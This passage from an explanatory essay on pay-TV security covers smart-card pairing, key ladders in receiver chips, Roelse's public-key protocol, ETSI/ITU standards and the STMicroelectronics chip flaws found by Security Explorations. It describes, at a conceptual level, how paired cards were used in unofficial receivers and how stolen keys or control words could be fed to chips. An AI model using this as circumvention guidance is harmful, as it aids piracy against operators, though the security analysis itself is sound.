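Pairing doesn't stop a dishonest subscriber from altering a genuine card either. In Scientific American's *June 12 digital TV deadline approaches*, Dennis Flaharty, head of the security company SypherMedia, describes subscribers who reprogrammed their cards to open channels they hadn't paid for. An altered card still has the right pairing key, so its receiver will accept what it sends. Flaharty also describes people without a subscription who bought pirate cards online and used them in generic receivers. If a generic receiver accepts unencrypted control words,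 there is no pairing to defeat.

Pairing could still have made clones harder to sell. If each of the operator's receivers accepts only control words encrypted with its own pairing key, a pirate has to find each customer's key and load it onto that customer's card instead of selling everyone the same clone. With VideoCrypt, one extraction had been enough for every decoder on the channel. So pairing may have protected DirecTV or Sky from clones used in their customers' existing boxes, if those boxes required an encrypted connection. It would have protected Dish much less, because its pirates were already using other companies' receivers.

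Pairing should work better against control word sharing, the attack it was designed to stop, but according to Nagra itself, sharing was still a serious problem in 2014. Many of the systems in use probably had weak pairing, left some receivers unpaired, or had keys stolen from at least one receiver model.

### VideoGuard cards in other receivers

The best-known attempts to get around pairing came from people who had paid for their channels. Sky built VideoGuard into the boxes it supplied, and its UK customers could not buy a licensed plug-in module to use their card in a television or another company's receiver. Sky paired every card with a box. Most of the cheaper channels would still play in a different box, but the sports and film channels required the paired one.

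Hobbyists who wanted to use a genuine card in other equipment could use the Dreambox or unofficial modules such as Dragon and T-Rex. *Satellite capture card* (Hill, 2006), a mailing-list exchange among people who built their own video recorders, quotes a user who said that the Dragon module could open Sky's channels with a standard card, but warned that Sky could change its encryption and break the module at any time. Some unofficial software could not process Sky's updates to the card, so owners had to put the card back into a Sky box for a few hours or overnight to keep it working.

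To open channels that required the paired box, the owner gave the software that box's serial number. This suggests that VideoGuard's pairing was weak at the time, although it doesn't show how the pairing worked. The card may only have checked the number, or it may have encrypted its output with a key that the hobbyists could calculate from the number. The difference hardly matters for security, because a key that anyone can calculate from a serial number isn't secret.

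Hobbyists believed the cards Sky issued in 2009 had closed this route, and there is some evidence that they were right, at least for some products. A poster in the British Expats thread *Freesat from Sky Cards* (2009) said subscribers could activate the replacement cards only in their original boxes. A user in another thread, *DVB-S, Sky's Encrypted Channels, PVR Functions*, reported that the new cards didn't work in Dragon or T-Rex modules and that a fix was unlikely.

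But the same user had moved to a Dreambox, and thought a Linux computer with a card reader would also work. In *Testing New White Sky UK Card*, another Dreambox owner said his receiver at first showed no subscription rights on his new card. He put the card in his Sky box, which authorised it at once, and when he moved it back, the Dreambox listed his rights. That doesn't prove he could watch every channel, and a few forum posts are weak evidence for a whole country. Still, some of these people were still trying to do what the new cards were supposed to prevent. The cards probably ended support for certain modules and made other methods less convenient, without fully preventing people from using them in other receivers.

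Sky Italia, which also used VideoGuard, seems to have changed its encryption that October to stop its cards from working in other receivers and to disrupt card-sharing networks, according to a satellite dealer's blog post, *Sky Cards to stop working on Non Sky* (2009). Many of those networks reported problems within days. The post has no information on whether they recovered.

### What subscribers lost

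Honest subscribers also lost the use of equipment they had bought. In *Looks like clear SKY ahead*, JDWestoby wrote that his new Sky card no longer worked with the T-Rex module in the computer he used to watch and record television. The card was legal, and he objected to paying Sky another £10 a month to record programmes he had already paid for. He was thinking of cancelling.

His complaint points to a second reason for operators to like pairing. Sky charged for recording, and a subscriber who could record on his own computer didn't need to pay Sky for it. Pairing keeps out competing receivers as well as pirates, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each reason mattered. Sometimes the operator stated the second aim openly. When the Nigerian operator My TV adopted Conax's pairing, the announcement in Digital TV News' *Sub-Sahara Africa's 'My TV' Secures DTH Operations With Conax Chipset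 Pairing* (2012) listed "eliminating use of unapproved receiver models" as one purpose. Others blamed the owners of the programmes, as when the German cable company htp told customers in its *Anleitung* (2015) that its licensors required pairing as protection against copying.

Pairing also made ordinary faults and equipment changes harder to deal with. htp's customers had to log in to a website to pair their card with a receiver or module. In the Sky support thread *Viewing card stopped working* (2024), a household with two boxes found that one of them no longer recognised its card as authorised. They couldn't pair it again online because Sky's website no longer showed the card's number. The household had ordered Sky's newer service four months earlier, and someone replied that placing such an order starts the cancellation of the old cards.

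Pairing does not have to limit subscribers to one company's boxes. The operator needs a key for the receiver's chip, but the cryptography works the same way whoever sold the receiver. NDS licensed VideoGuard for outside equipment in some markets. Next TV's *NDS Gains CableCARD Clearance* reports that NDS won certification for a module that worked in American cable boxes and televisions from different manufacturers. Sky Deutschland launched VideoGuard modules for televisions in January 2011, according to Digital TV News' *NDS Secures Sky Deutschland CI+ Modules* (2011). Sky's decision not to offer a module in the UK was therefore a business or security choice, not a technical requirement of VideoGuard.

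A fully open market in receivers is harder to achieve, because people must be able to keep a receiver when they or their operator change access suppliers. Roelse points out in a patent that if the old supplier has the chip's root key, it could publish the key after losing the contract and ruin the receiver's security. Chip makers could keep the root keys themselves, but they don't want the liability. In *Flexible chipset pairing*, Lee, Son and Oh also treat the restrictions on where a card can work as a problem, and propose a different way to distribute the keys.

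Roelse's solution gives each chip a private key that nobody else needs to know, and a matching public key that every operator can use. An operator picks a pairing key, encrypts it with the chip's public key and signs the message. The chip never accepts a control word directly, because pirates could then use the public key to feed it stolen ones. Instead, it receives a random number r, encrypted under the pairing key, and calculates the control word CW = h(r, operator's public key), where h is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A pirate who has stolen CW therefore cannot work back to r. Even if he has r, he cannot encrypt it for another receiver without the pairing key that the operator signed for that receiver.

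The European standards body ETSI adopted the scheme, which lets operators change suppliers without replacing receivers and recover even if thieves steal every secret outside the chips. But a thief who extracts the secrets from one authorised chip can still read its control words and share them.

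## Key ladders inside the receiver's chip

In the strongest form of pairing, the receiver's software handles only encrypted control words, and the descrambling chip decrypts them in a fixed circuit called a key ladder. The circuit uses the root key, which the manufacturer fixed in the chip, to decrypt a second key. It uses the second key to decrypt a third, and so on down to the control word. The software supplies the encrypted keys but never receives the decrypted ones.

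A key ladder makes an encrypted control word useless outside one chip, but it does not check whether the viewer has paid. The card, or software that replaces the card, still decides whether to supply the control word.

### Three decryptions in a row

A common design has three steps. SCTE's *Open Media Security (OMS) Root Key Derivation Profiles and Test Vectors* (2018), a standard from the American society of cable engineers, describes one. Let R be the root key, and let E(k, x) and D(k, x) stand for encrypting and decrypting x with key k. The chip receives three encrypted values and calculates:

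- K2 = D(R, E(R, K2));
- K1 = D(K2, E(K2, K1));
- CW = D(K1, E(K1, CW)).

R, K2 and K1 are each 128 bits long, the control word is 64 or 128 bits, and D is a standard cipher, either AES or Triple DES.

In this example, the Browns' root key is 31, the Greens' is 76, and both are watching a channel whose control word is 42. As before, the toy cipher encrypts by adding the key and keeping the last two digits, so the chip decrypts by subtracting the key.

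| Step | Browns' chip receives | It calculates | Greens' chip receives | It calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 − 31 = 64 (K2) | 96 | 96 − 76 = 20 (K2) |
| 2 | 81 | 81 − 64 = 17 (K1) | 05 | 05 − 20 = 85 (K1) |
| 3 | 59 | 59 − 17 = 42 (CW) | 27 | 27 − 85 = 42 (CW) |

K1 here is the pairing key, and the last row shows the numbers the two cards send to their receivers. A thief can copy every number in the "receives" columns, because they all pass through ordinary software, but he can't use them without one of the keys.

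With a ladder, the card needs only K1, and the operator can replace K1 or K2 over the air. Encrypting control words directly under R would save two steps, but the card would then have to hold R, and anyone who broke into the card would get the one key that nobody can change. The number of intermediate keys varies. The Conax system in Poland apparently had only one, a pairing key between the root key and the control word, while a later European standard allows up to 24.

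### What each stolen key is worth

The higher up the ladder a thief gets, the longer his access lasts and the harder it is for the operator to end it. Suppose he learns one of the Browns' keys:

| He learns | He can decrypt | How the operator recovers |
|---|---|---|
| CW (42) | One channel, for about ten seconds at most | Waits for the next control word |
| K1 (17) | Every control word sent to the Browns' chip | Sends a new K1, encrypted under K2 |
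| K2 (64) | All of that, and every new K1 | Sends a new K2, encrypted under R |
| R (31) | All of that, and every new K2 | Stops supplying that chip, and replaces it if the Browns are honest |

None of these keys decrypts the Greens' messages. If the thief tries the Browns' root key on the three numbers sent to the Greens, he gets 65, then 40, and ends with 87 instead of 42. But one broken chip is enough to feed a sharing network, as is one stolen pairing key.

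The same key encrypts and decrypts, so a stolen key can also be used to encrypt messages to the chip. If the Browns' K1 has been extracted, they can cancel their subscription, buy the control word 42 from a pirate, add 17, and give their chip 59. The chip has no way to check whether the message came from the operator. To sell to people with the operator's own receivers, a pirate therefore has to extract a separate key for each customer.

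All this depends on every chip having a different root key. If the manufacturer had put 31 in all of them, extracting it once would compromise them all, as happened with VideoCrypt. But the lower keys don't always differ between chips. An operator without cards has no device in the home to re-encrypt each control word, and it can't broadcast a separate copy for every household. It can instead give all paying subscribers' chips the same K1 and broadcast one encrypted copy of each control word for everyone. K1 is then a service key, and a thief who gets it from one chip can decrypt the control words meant for all of them until the operator has sent each subscriber a new K1.

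### Four rules for the circuit

These calculations protect nothing if the receiver's owner can read the intermediate results. Security Explorations' *The Origin and Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in ST Chipsets* (2019) lists four rules from a key ladder standard that ETSI published in 2010.

The whole key ladder, including the descrambler and the memory that holds the root key, must be on one chip. Otherwise a key or control word has to travel along a wire between two chips, where a thief can tap it as easily as the connection between card and receiver.

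The receiver's main processor must not be able to read or write any of the keys. Owners can replace the software on that processor, so if it could read K1, a program that printed K1 would work on every receiver of that model. An owner who could write K1 could set it to a known number, such as 50, then encrypt stolen control words under 50 and feed them to the chip without extracting a key from it.

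Software may use the ladder only for the fixed steps in the design. This rule is easy to overlook, because a chip can leak a key even if software cannot read any key directly. Suppose a chip has a general-purpose command that decrypts any number with K2 and returns the result. The Browns can submit 81, the encrypted K1 that they have seen going into the chip, and get back K1, which is 17, without ever learning K2. In a proper ladder, the result of each decryption can go only to the next step.

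The fourth rule lets software write the control word but never read it. The ladder passes the control word straight to the descrambler. The control word needs this protection because, unlike the other keys in the ladder, it has to be the same in every home watching the channel. Software has to be able to write it because some channels and some older cards supply it unencrypted. But this also lets a pirate's customer enter a stolen control word, so ETSI later required that manufacturers be able to permanently block software from writing it.

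Three of the four rules were broken by the STMicroelectronics chips in the Polish receivers, according to Security Explorations.

SCTE's ladder has one output that software can read, so its fixed steps must be designed to keep that output from revealing a key. The card or operator can test a chip by sending it a random number. The chip decrypts the number and returns the result, which only a chip with the right keys can produce. If the chip used K2 for this decryption, the Browns could submit 81 as the "random" number and read K1 in the reply. The chip therefore calculates a separate key, A = D(K2, K2), and uses it only for these tests.

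### The list of root keys

Calculating E(R, K2) requires R, so someone outside the chip has to know R as well. The chip maker therefore has to hand over its list of serial numbers and root keys. With SCTE's key lengths, a serial number and a secret together take up 24 bytes, so a list for ten million receivers is about 240 megabytes.

A thief who copied that list could decrypt the keys in every chip's ladder without opening any of the chips. The operator could send out new K2s, but it would have to encrypt them under root keys the thief already had. Roelse concludes that the only remedy is to replace every receiver. He argues this from the design and gives no example of such a theft in pay-TV. A company whose list was stolen would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

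SCTE's standard reduces the damage by giving each access supplier different root keys for the same chips. The chip holds a secret S of its own and a "mask key" M, which the manufacturer may use in several models. For a supplier with the identification number v, the chip calculates:

- Sᵥ = E(S, v);
- Mᵥ = E(M, v);
- Rᵥ = E(Sᵥ, Mᵥ) ⊕ Mᵥ,

where ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The supplier receives Rᵥ for each chip and cannot work back to S or to another supplier's root keys. (In the standard's worked example, S spells out "welcometomyparty".) A supplier that loses its contract can therefore publish its own list without harming its successor. An operator could probably also recover from the theft of one supplier's list by moving to an unused supplier number, which would give every chip a new root key.

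But someone has to keep S for every chip to calculate the next supplier's list. If thieves get the stored S values, changing the supplier number doesn't help, because they can calculate the new list too.

Some designs instead put the same public key in every chip, and the chips accept only messages signed with the matching private key. Anyone who stole that private key could sign messages that every chip would accept. The operator could not then replace the key pair, because the public key is fixed in the chips.

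### Roelse's protocol

Roelse's protocol has no central secret of this kind, because each chip's private key stays inside the chip. A certification authority keeps a list of the matching public keys, which anyone may see. Step by step, the protocol works like this:

1. The operator creates its own key pair for signing messages. Call its public key A.
2. For each receiver, the operator picks a link key L, which does the job of the pairing key. It encrypts L with the chip's public key, adds the chip's serial number and signs the result. An EMM delivers this message, along with a copy of L for the card.
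3. For each new control word, the operator picks a random number r and calculates CW = h(r, A) with the hash function h. It scrambles the channel with CW but puts r in the ECM.
4. The card decrypts the ECM, encrypts r under L and passes it to the chip.
5. The chip checks the signature with A, decrypts L with its private key, decrypts r with L, and calculates CW for itself.

The slow public-key steps happen only when the operator sets up or replaces a link key. The ECMs, which change every few seconds, need only ordinary encryption, and all authorised cards can share them as before.

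Unusually, the chip has no built-in list of trusted operators. It accepts a message signed by anyone, as long as the sender supplies the public key for checking the signature. A pirate can therefore create his own key pair, encrypt a link key for any chip, sign the message and have the chip accept it. This doesn't help him, because the hash makes his public key produce a different control word from the operator's, even with the same r.

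In a toy version, h multiplies its two inputs and keeps the last two digits. The operator's public key is 7 and r is 6, so the control word is 42. A pirate who has stolen that control word wants to feed it to the Greens' receiver using his own public key, 13. If he sends r = 6, the chip calculates 13 × 6 = 78 and the picture stays scrambled. He needs an r whose product with 13 ends in 42. In this toy version he can find one, since 13 × 34 = 442. With a real hash function, he has no practical way to find such an r before the control word changes.

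The pirate could also reuse the operator's signed message to the Greens' chip, and the chip would then use the right public key, 7. But he would need the Greens' link key to encrypt r = 6.

### Recovering without new receivers

If thieves broke into the operator and the certification authority and stole the signing keys, every link key, the list of chips and the secrets in the cards, they could read all the control words and send any message to any chip. With a symmetric ladder, in which the operator and the chip share a secret, they would also have R, and the operator would have to write off its receivers.

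With Roelse's protocol, the operator first gets the thieves out of its computers and updates or replaces the cards. The certification authority makes a new signing key and issues new certificates for the chips' existing public keys. The operator then creates a new signing key pair, picks a new link key for each chip, and encrypts that link key with the chip's public key. Finally, it starts calculating control words from its new public key.

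The receivers are the same ones as before, but the thieves can only copy the new link-key messages, not decrypt them, because the private keys never left the chips. Their old link keys don't help, because the operator no longer encrypts anything with them. They still have the old signing key, but a message signed with it now leads to the wrong control word.

The messages are large but manageable. In ETSI's version, each consists of a 64-bit serial number, 2,048 bits of encrypted link key and a 2,048-bit signature, or 520 bytes. An operator with ten million receivers that reserved one megabit per second for them could send one to each receiver in about twelve hours. It would have to repeat them for some time, because many receivers would be switched off and none could confirm that the message had arrived.

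The list of public keys must still be correct, even though it no longer has to be secret. If the thieves had added public keys of their own, the operator would encrypt new link keys for "chips" that were really the thieves' computers. After a break-in, the authority needs a copy of the list that it knows nobody has altered.

The protocol also doesn't repair a broken chip. Roelse suggests finding chips that leak control words with a traitor-tracing scheme, which identifies the device a leak comes from, and then cutting them off. A non-subscriber's chip that only receives stolen control words is harder to find. Roelse accepts that finding it may be impossible, but notes that pirates would have to break into each of these chips separately. If a chip model had a flaw that let software read the private key, breaking into each chip might only require downloading a program.

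### The ETSI and ITU standards

ETSI's *Embedded Common Interface (ECI) for exchangeable CA/DRM solutions* (2017) turned the protocol into a specification for chip makers. It uses RSA for the key pairs, AES for the link keys and SHA-256 as the hash function. The ladder and the descrambler must be on a single chip. Only those two circuits may have access to the control word, and only the ladder may have access to the other secrets.

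In ETSI's design, the hash can also include the public keys of up to 16 senders, so several access systems can share one broadcast. The chip accepts a link key from any of these senders that the operator has authorised, and every accepted key leads to the same control word. The hash also includes 64 bits of usage rules, which determine whether the chip may use the control word to encrypt (as a video recorder must), to decrypt or both, and with which ciphers. If someone alters the rules on the way to the chip, the hash produces a different control word and the picture stays scrambled. Kahn and Levy had similarly protected their pairing flag by making it part of the key.

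The standard is weaker than the protocol needs on how chips get their keys. It says that a chip "should" generate its own key pair, so that nobody else ever knows the private key, but in ETSI's drafting language "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A manufacturer may instead generate the keys on a factory computer and load them into the chips, provided it keeps them confidential while doing so. If the factory keeps a copy, on purpose or in a forgotten backup, there is again a central database of secrets that someone can steal, and the main advantage over the older ladders is lost. An operator can't tell from the public keys which method the manufacturer used.

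When a chip generates its own private keys, poor random numbers could make them guessable. ETSI therefore requires the generator's input to contain at least 128 bits of real randomness.

The ITU adopted the same ladder in April 2020 in ITU-T's *Embedded common interface for exchangeable CA/DRM solutions; The advanced security system* (2020), which is still in force. Its approval was contentious because the ladder was part of a much larger package meant to let viewers switch between access systems on one device. ITU-T's *Summary of discussion points on Embedded Common Interface (ECI)* (2020) records objections from Israel, Australia, Samsung, Sky and MovieLabs, the Hollywood studios' technology group. They complained that the specifications ran to more than 500 pages and that nobody had built the system. Samsung's chip division expected the system to make chips more expensive, and Sky said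 that no chip on the market supported it. The editors replied that modern chips should be able to handle it.

Roelse's argument for recovery is convincing in theory, but if the objectors were right, no operator had yet had a chance to try recovery on receivers in people's homes by 2020.

### One shared ladder or several private ones

Some access suppliers didn't want a standard ladder. Nagra argued against one in *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016), a white paper that also attacked rivals' cardless systems. It argued that a published ladder used by many operators offers pirates "the biggest possible payoff", because whoever breaks it can steal from all of them. Nagra recommended its own alternative, Nagra On-Chip Security (NOCS), a secret design that chip makers build into their products. Nagra was writing about ETSI's symmetric ladder of 2010. The version based on Roelse's protocol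 came out a year after the paper.

The argument about payoffs is partly right, because pirates did choose their targets by profit. But a standard ladder specifies a sequence of calculations, and each manufacturer designs its own circuit to perform them. The chips don't all share the same key, either. A pirate who finds a mistake in one manufacturer's circuit can attack only the receivers that contain it. To break all of them at once, he would need a flaw in the sequence itself, which consists of a few decryptions with well-studied ciphers.

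Nagra's own block, NOCS, was also a large target. Nagra (2011) announced that manufacturers had produced more than 80 million chips containing it since 2003, including nearly 22 million in 2010. An undated product page, *Security Services Platform Features*, names nine chip makers with certified products, including Broadcom, Intel and STMicroelectronics. If Nagra supplied the same circuit to all of them, a mistake in it could affect chips from more manufacturers than a mistake in one company's version of the ETSI ladder.

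Nagra's better argument was that a supplier should design and test the whole chain itself, because chip makers' mistakes had recently exposed some older access systems to control word sharing. The STMicroelectronics case supports the point about chip makers, since the weaknesses Security Explorations found were in the chip and not in the idea of a ladder. But this is a reason to make one competent company responsible for the circuit, not to keep the design secret, since Nagra could have built and tested a published ladder just as carefully.

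Secrecy does have some value, because a pirate must spend time and money working out what a secret circuit does before attacking it. Nagra quotes a review in which the consultancy Farncombe judged that proprietary algorithms and ladders made an attack on NOCS "less likely" than if the system had relied on software and the standard ladder alone. This is weak evidence, because Farncombe was reviewing a Nagra product, Nagra chose the quotation, and the comparison was with a system that also had weaker software. Kuhn thought obscurity delayed card pirates by only a few days. Reverse-engineering a circuit buried in a large modern chip should take longer, but every copy contains the same secret, so pirates have to discover it only once.

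Israel asked the ITU to let each supplier have its own ladder, so that a breach of one would not spread to the others, and cited India's telecommunications regulator in support. This argument didn't rely on secrecy, since the ladders could differ even if all of them were public. The ITU's editors refused because a common ladder lets viewers change access systems without replacing their devices. SCTE's and ETSI's designs already give each supplier separate keys, which keeps a theft of one supplier's keys from affecting the others but doesn't protect against a flaw in a circuit that all suppliers use.

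Supporters of open designs usually say that public review finds mistakes before pirates do. That happened to some extent at the ITU. Samsung, for example, questioned whether SHA-256 would be strong enough after 2025 and asked for a longer hash. The editors kept SHA-256 and said they could change it in a later revision. When Sky asked for an independent review by a professional body, they answered that two and a half years of work by ITU experts was "the best possible peer review", which was probably an overstatement. Publication lets outsiders look for flaws, but few will spend months on a 500-page specification that nobody has built. A review of the specification also won't find errors that a manufacturer makes later in the silicon.

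Openness has a clearer benefit for operators, who can change suppliers without buying new receivers. Nagra had a commercial interest in this because it sold access systems and certified the chips that worked with them. An operator that depended on NOCS needed Nagra's cooperation to switch to a competitor, whereas one whose receivers had a standard ladder did not. Nagra disputed that NOCS locked customers in. In *Broadcom Embeds Latest Generation of NOCS* (2011), it said that certified chips supported "a true multi CA/DRM environment", meaning several access systems side by side. Even so, Nagra would control a part of the chip that its competitors' customers depended on.

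The other side had interests too, since Roelse worked for Irdeto, which competes with Nagra. ETSI's 2010 standard let chip makers derive the root key by a secret method, so the ladder Nagra criticised for being public was partly private. SCTE discouraged secret methods because they might be covered by patents that nobody else knew about and would keep products from different companies from working together, rather than because of security concerns.

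Nobody has published a fair comparison of how often open and proprietary ladders fail. Nagra pointed out that cardless systems, many of which used the standard ladder, mostly protected cheap channels in markets such as India and Indonesia, where pirates had less to gain. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well the ladder would resist a determined attack. The advantage of Roelse's protocol doesn't depend on which kind of ladder fails less often, because a supplier with a secret ladder could also let each chip generate its own private key and keep no copy.

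## A key ladder that failed: the STMicroelectronics receiver chips

The Polish receivers that Security Explorations broke had the strong form of pairing, with the key ladder inside the descrambling chip. The chips came from STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian company then one of the largest makers of receiver chips. In 2012 the researchers showed that software alone could extract control words from two of these chips and the pairing key from one. In 2018 they did the same to a version that had resisted their earlier attacks.

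### What the researchers obtained in 2012

Security Explorations is a small Polish company run by its founder, Adam Gowdiak. It did the work unpaid, over about a year and a half, to find out whether internet-connected receivers put their owners at risk. The researchers started with four receiver models that Advanced Digital Broadcast (ADB) had built for ITI Neovision, whose satellite service later became NC+. They first took control of the receivers' software, then used it to study the chips without opening them. They said the hardest part was working out the instructions of an unknown processor inside the chip.

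They obtained unencrypted control words from the older chip, the STi7100, and both the control words and the pairing key from the STi7111. They then sent control words over a network from one paired receiver to another, which could use them despite having a different pairing key.

They did not report extracting the root key, and they did not need it. Sending the receiver a new pairing key would not have shut out a thief, because he could use the same flaw in the chip to get the new key.

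The flaw also undid much of the benefit of giving every chip different keys. A pirate could write one program and run it on every receiver that contained the chip, instead of paying for laboratory work on each customer's chip. Security engineers call this a class break, meaning an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design.

The researchers found that a web page could install malware on a receiver without the owner noticing, so a pirate could have taken control words from an honest subscriber's box. An operator that traced the leak and switched off the card would have punished an innocent subscriber. Gowdiak also told Softpedia, in *We had a great talk with the CEO of Security Explorations* (2012), that software could permanently change the chip's settings. He thought an attacker could use this to destroy chips, but he had not tried it.

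ITI Neovision and ADB played down the findings. Security Explorations quotes statements in which the two companies described "potential bugs" and "tests conducted in a controlled environment", and claimed that the research had proved the Conax system's "immunity to illegal hacking". They also said that nobody had abused the service, which may well have been true but doesn't show that nobody could. Outsiders could not easily check, because the web company involved soon closed the route the researchers had used to get into the receivers.

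### How the design exposed the keys

According to Security Explorations, the STi7111 broke three of the four key ladder rules that ETSI published in 2010. The whole ladder was on one chip, but software could use the keys outside the ladder's fixed steps, a processor could read keys that should have been hidden, and software could read the control word.

The count slightly favors the researchers' case. ETSI's rule about reading keys applies to the receiver's main processor, and the STi7111's main processor complied with it, so the chip arguably met the letter of the rule. This made no difference to its security, because a smaller processor on the same chip did not comply, and an attacker could run a program on that one instead.

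STMicroelectronics could not have followed the published rules when it designed the chip, because the datasheet dates from 2007. The researchers argue that the company should have corrected later chips once the rules were available.

The company never published an explanation, so the causes are partly guesswork. The researchers suspect that the chip was too flexible. The STi7111 seems to have offered general commands for encrypting, decrypting and loading keys, which the receiver's software combined to make a ladder. Anyone who controlled that software could combine them differently. To make such a chip safe, its designers have to find and block every harmful combination, whereas a circuit limited to the ladder's fixed steps has only one sequence to check.

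The researchers suggest that the chip's root key, which decrypted pairing keys, may also have protected data in the receiver's flash memory. Software has to be able to read that data after decryption, but it must never be able to read a decrypted pairing key. If the same key does both jobs, nothing about an encrypted number shows which rule applies to it. SCTE's ladder avoids a similar conflict by calculating a separate key for its test replies.

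By the researchers' account, STMicroelectronics offered one explanation when it met them in Paris on 13 February 2012. The company said its engineers had concentrated on physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip while it runs or measuring its emissions, and had not considered an attack that used only software.

The mistake was understandable, because card pirates had spent years attacking chips in laboratories. But it meant the engineers had prepared for the attack that was harder to turn into a business.

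The researchers warn that receiver chips from Broadcom, HiSilicon and ALi could have similar flaws if their commands are equally general. They had not tested those chips, so the warning only justifies investigating them.

### A new flaw in a corrected chip

In 2017 the researchers returned to the receivers because neither STMicroelectronics nor NC+ would say whether anyone had fixed them. Security Explorations' *Security of NC+ SAT TV platform and ST chipsets* (2019) reports that the vulnerable models still had the chip flaws seven years after the disclosure.

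A newer model, the ITI-2851S, resisted the 2012 attacks, although it also contained an STi7111, apparently a corrected one. According to Security Explorations' *Exploitation Framework for STMicroelectronics DVB chipsets*, software could no longer read the memory that had exposed the keys, and a setting in the chip seemed to indicate a hardware fix. NC+ had also left this model out of a campaign to replace vulnerable receivers. The first mentions of the ITI-2851S date from March 2013, 14 months after the researchers reported the flaws, which they thought was long enough for a simple change to the chip.

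In 2018 they found a different flaw in this version and again obtained the pairing key and control words. To check the result, they tuned the new receiver and an old one to the same channel. They recovered the same control words from both, even though the receivers had different pairing keys.

The new flaw was that the chip let software write certain keys in separate parts, when it should have accepted only a complete key in one step. Gowdiak (2019), in *Details of a vulnerability in STMicroelectronics' chipset*, attributed this to the chip's design and wrote that it "probably cannot be fixed", only mitigated. He could not tell whether he had found a way around a deliberate fix or an unrelated mistake, because STMicroelectronics would not discuss what it had changed. Either way, the change had stopped software from reading the keys, but software could still interfere with them.

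### What the evaluation missed

Conax required receivers with pairing to pass a functionality test and a security evaluation, and did not let manufacturers certify their own equipment (Digital TV News, *Conax with extra level of content security through Chipset Pairing*, 2008). Conax's chief executive, Berit Svendsen, said this gave manufacturers an incentive to supply the most secure receivers, and that security had improved significantly. When Security Explorations announced its findings, it noted that the receivers and chips had been through what Conax called a "rigorous evaluation and testing regime".

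Conax gave chips security levels, which manufacturers advertised. For example, Advanced Television's *ALi’s STB chipsets M3383 and M3603 deliver Conax chipset pairing* (2011) reports that two chips had received "level 4 certification", which it says met most of the industry's security demands. More than a year after the disclosure, Conax still had not told the researchers what level it had given the Polish receivers and their chips, according to Security Explorations' *PoC code for digital SAT TV research released* (2013).

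Without Conax's test reports, we cannot know whether its evaluators looked for software attacks on the chip and missed them, or never looked. Other evaluations from the period show how such attacks could have gone untested. Advanced Television's *Cryptography, Riscure certify Broadcom STB SoC* (2013) describes a programme that certified a receiver chip against attacks that measure its power consumption. Those attacks are a real threat, but a chip could pass this test and still have commands that let software misuse its keys.

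Evaluations of receiver software could also miss this flaw. The *Methodology for the Software Evaluation of Set-Top Box* (2014), from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, is based on a document drafted for Canal+, whose parent group held a majority of NC+. The method is demanding in some ways, since evaluators get a development receiver with full administrator access and must check that the software uses a trusted component to store secrets. But it excludes hardware security, and its cryptographic scoring leaves out the chip and any content protection that relies on it. Evaluators therefore don't have to check what the chip lets software do with secrets once it has received them.

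The STMicroelectronics flaws were hardware mistakes that an attacker could exploit through software. Laboratories could miss them even with competent testing if they only tested the chip against physical probing, or only tested the software and assumed the chip was sound. To find such flaws, a tester has to take full control of the receiver's software and then attack the chip with every available command.

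That takes time. ANSSI allows 40 person-days for the receiver and another 10 for its cryptography, whereas Security Explorations spent about a year and a half. A pirate with a large enough market can also fund work of that length. ANSSI warns that no evaluation can guarantee that a product has no exploitable flaws.

Certification of the equipment also doesn't cover everything an operator does with it. In February 2012, Conax told the researchers that the two problems they had reported to it were not security bugs. Later that month it said one of them came from running the affected service in a way specific to older Conax systems. If so, even a perfect evaluation of the receiver would have missed that problem.

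### Over 20 companies, few answers

Within days, STMicroelectronics confirmed that it had received the researchers' report, and in March 2012 it asked them technical questions. But it refused to say which chips were vulnerable, because that information was confidential. The researchers say the company also warned that publishing the method would damage it and others in the industry, and hinted at a business relationship if they disclosed less. STMicroelectronics left the receiver-chip business in 2016, but the STi7111 was still in volume production in April 2018.

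The company had a legitimate reason to keep the list private, since pirates could have used it to choose which receivers to buy. It could have warned its customers in confidence, and may have done so. But subscribers and film studios had no way to find out whether a particular receiver was safe.

In 2018 the researchers asked the French, Italian and American governments' computer emergency teams for help. The French team replied that passing on such information was not its role, and the Italian team stopped answering. The American team marked the case as resolved, although the researchers had received nothing. The researchers suspected a conflict of interest in Europe, because the French and Italian governments each owned 13.8% of STMicroelectronics, but had no evidence that this influenced anyone.

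In February 2019 they wrote to more than 20 operators, receiver makers and access suppliers. They asked whether the 2012 flaws had affected each company, and what STMicroelectronics had told it. After two weeks they had these replies:

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| AT&T, owner of DirecTV | It did not use these chips in any of its equipment |
| Irdeto | Confidentiality agreements prevented it from answering, and the matter was for STMicroelectronics |
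| Arris | It took security seriously and carried out "due diligence" |
| Verimatrix | No information |

Only AT&T answered the question. Sky, Dish, Samsung and Kudelski (Nagra's parent company, which by then owned Conax) were among those that did not reply. Security Explorations concluded that the silent companies were probably affected. This is a weak inference, because large companies often ignore unsolicited questions, and Security Explorations sent many of its questions to press offices. HBO, which got a separate letter about its films, answered with what looks like a standard refusal to accept unsolicited ideas.

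On 20 February, Gowdiak published the full technical details and working code because, he said, nobody had shown any interest. The researchers had kept their tools for studying the chip private for nearly six years, which gave the companies a fair chance to act. Publication let outsiders check the findings, but it also gave pirates a working method for attacking receivers that their owners could not repair.

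### How many chips had the flaws

The researchers themselves estimated that hundreds of millions of chips could be affected, based partly on a 2008 presentation in which STMicroelectronics said it had shipped 541 million chips. That figure probably covers many kinds of video decoder chips, including those in televisions and DVD players, and many of them would never have done pairing. The researchers confirmed flaws only in the STi7100 and the STi7111. They suspected other chips from the same two generations because they had the same basic architecture, but admitted they could not say how many were vulnerable.

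They also speculated, without giving an example, that STMicroelectronics had reused the faulty circuit in passports, bank cards and SIM cards. The company could have settled the question by publishing a list, but its silence doesn't make the highest estimate likely.

Security Explorations also had a commercial interest in the story. By 2018 it was selling the results of its new research, as its *NC+ SAT TV Platform* (2018) discloses, and it had offered to review NC+'s security. This is a reason to be careful with its estimates of the impact, but not to doubt the flaws, since it published code that others could test.

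### Repairing or cutting off receivers already in homes

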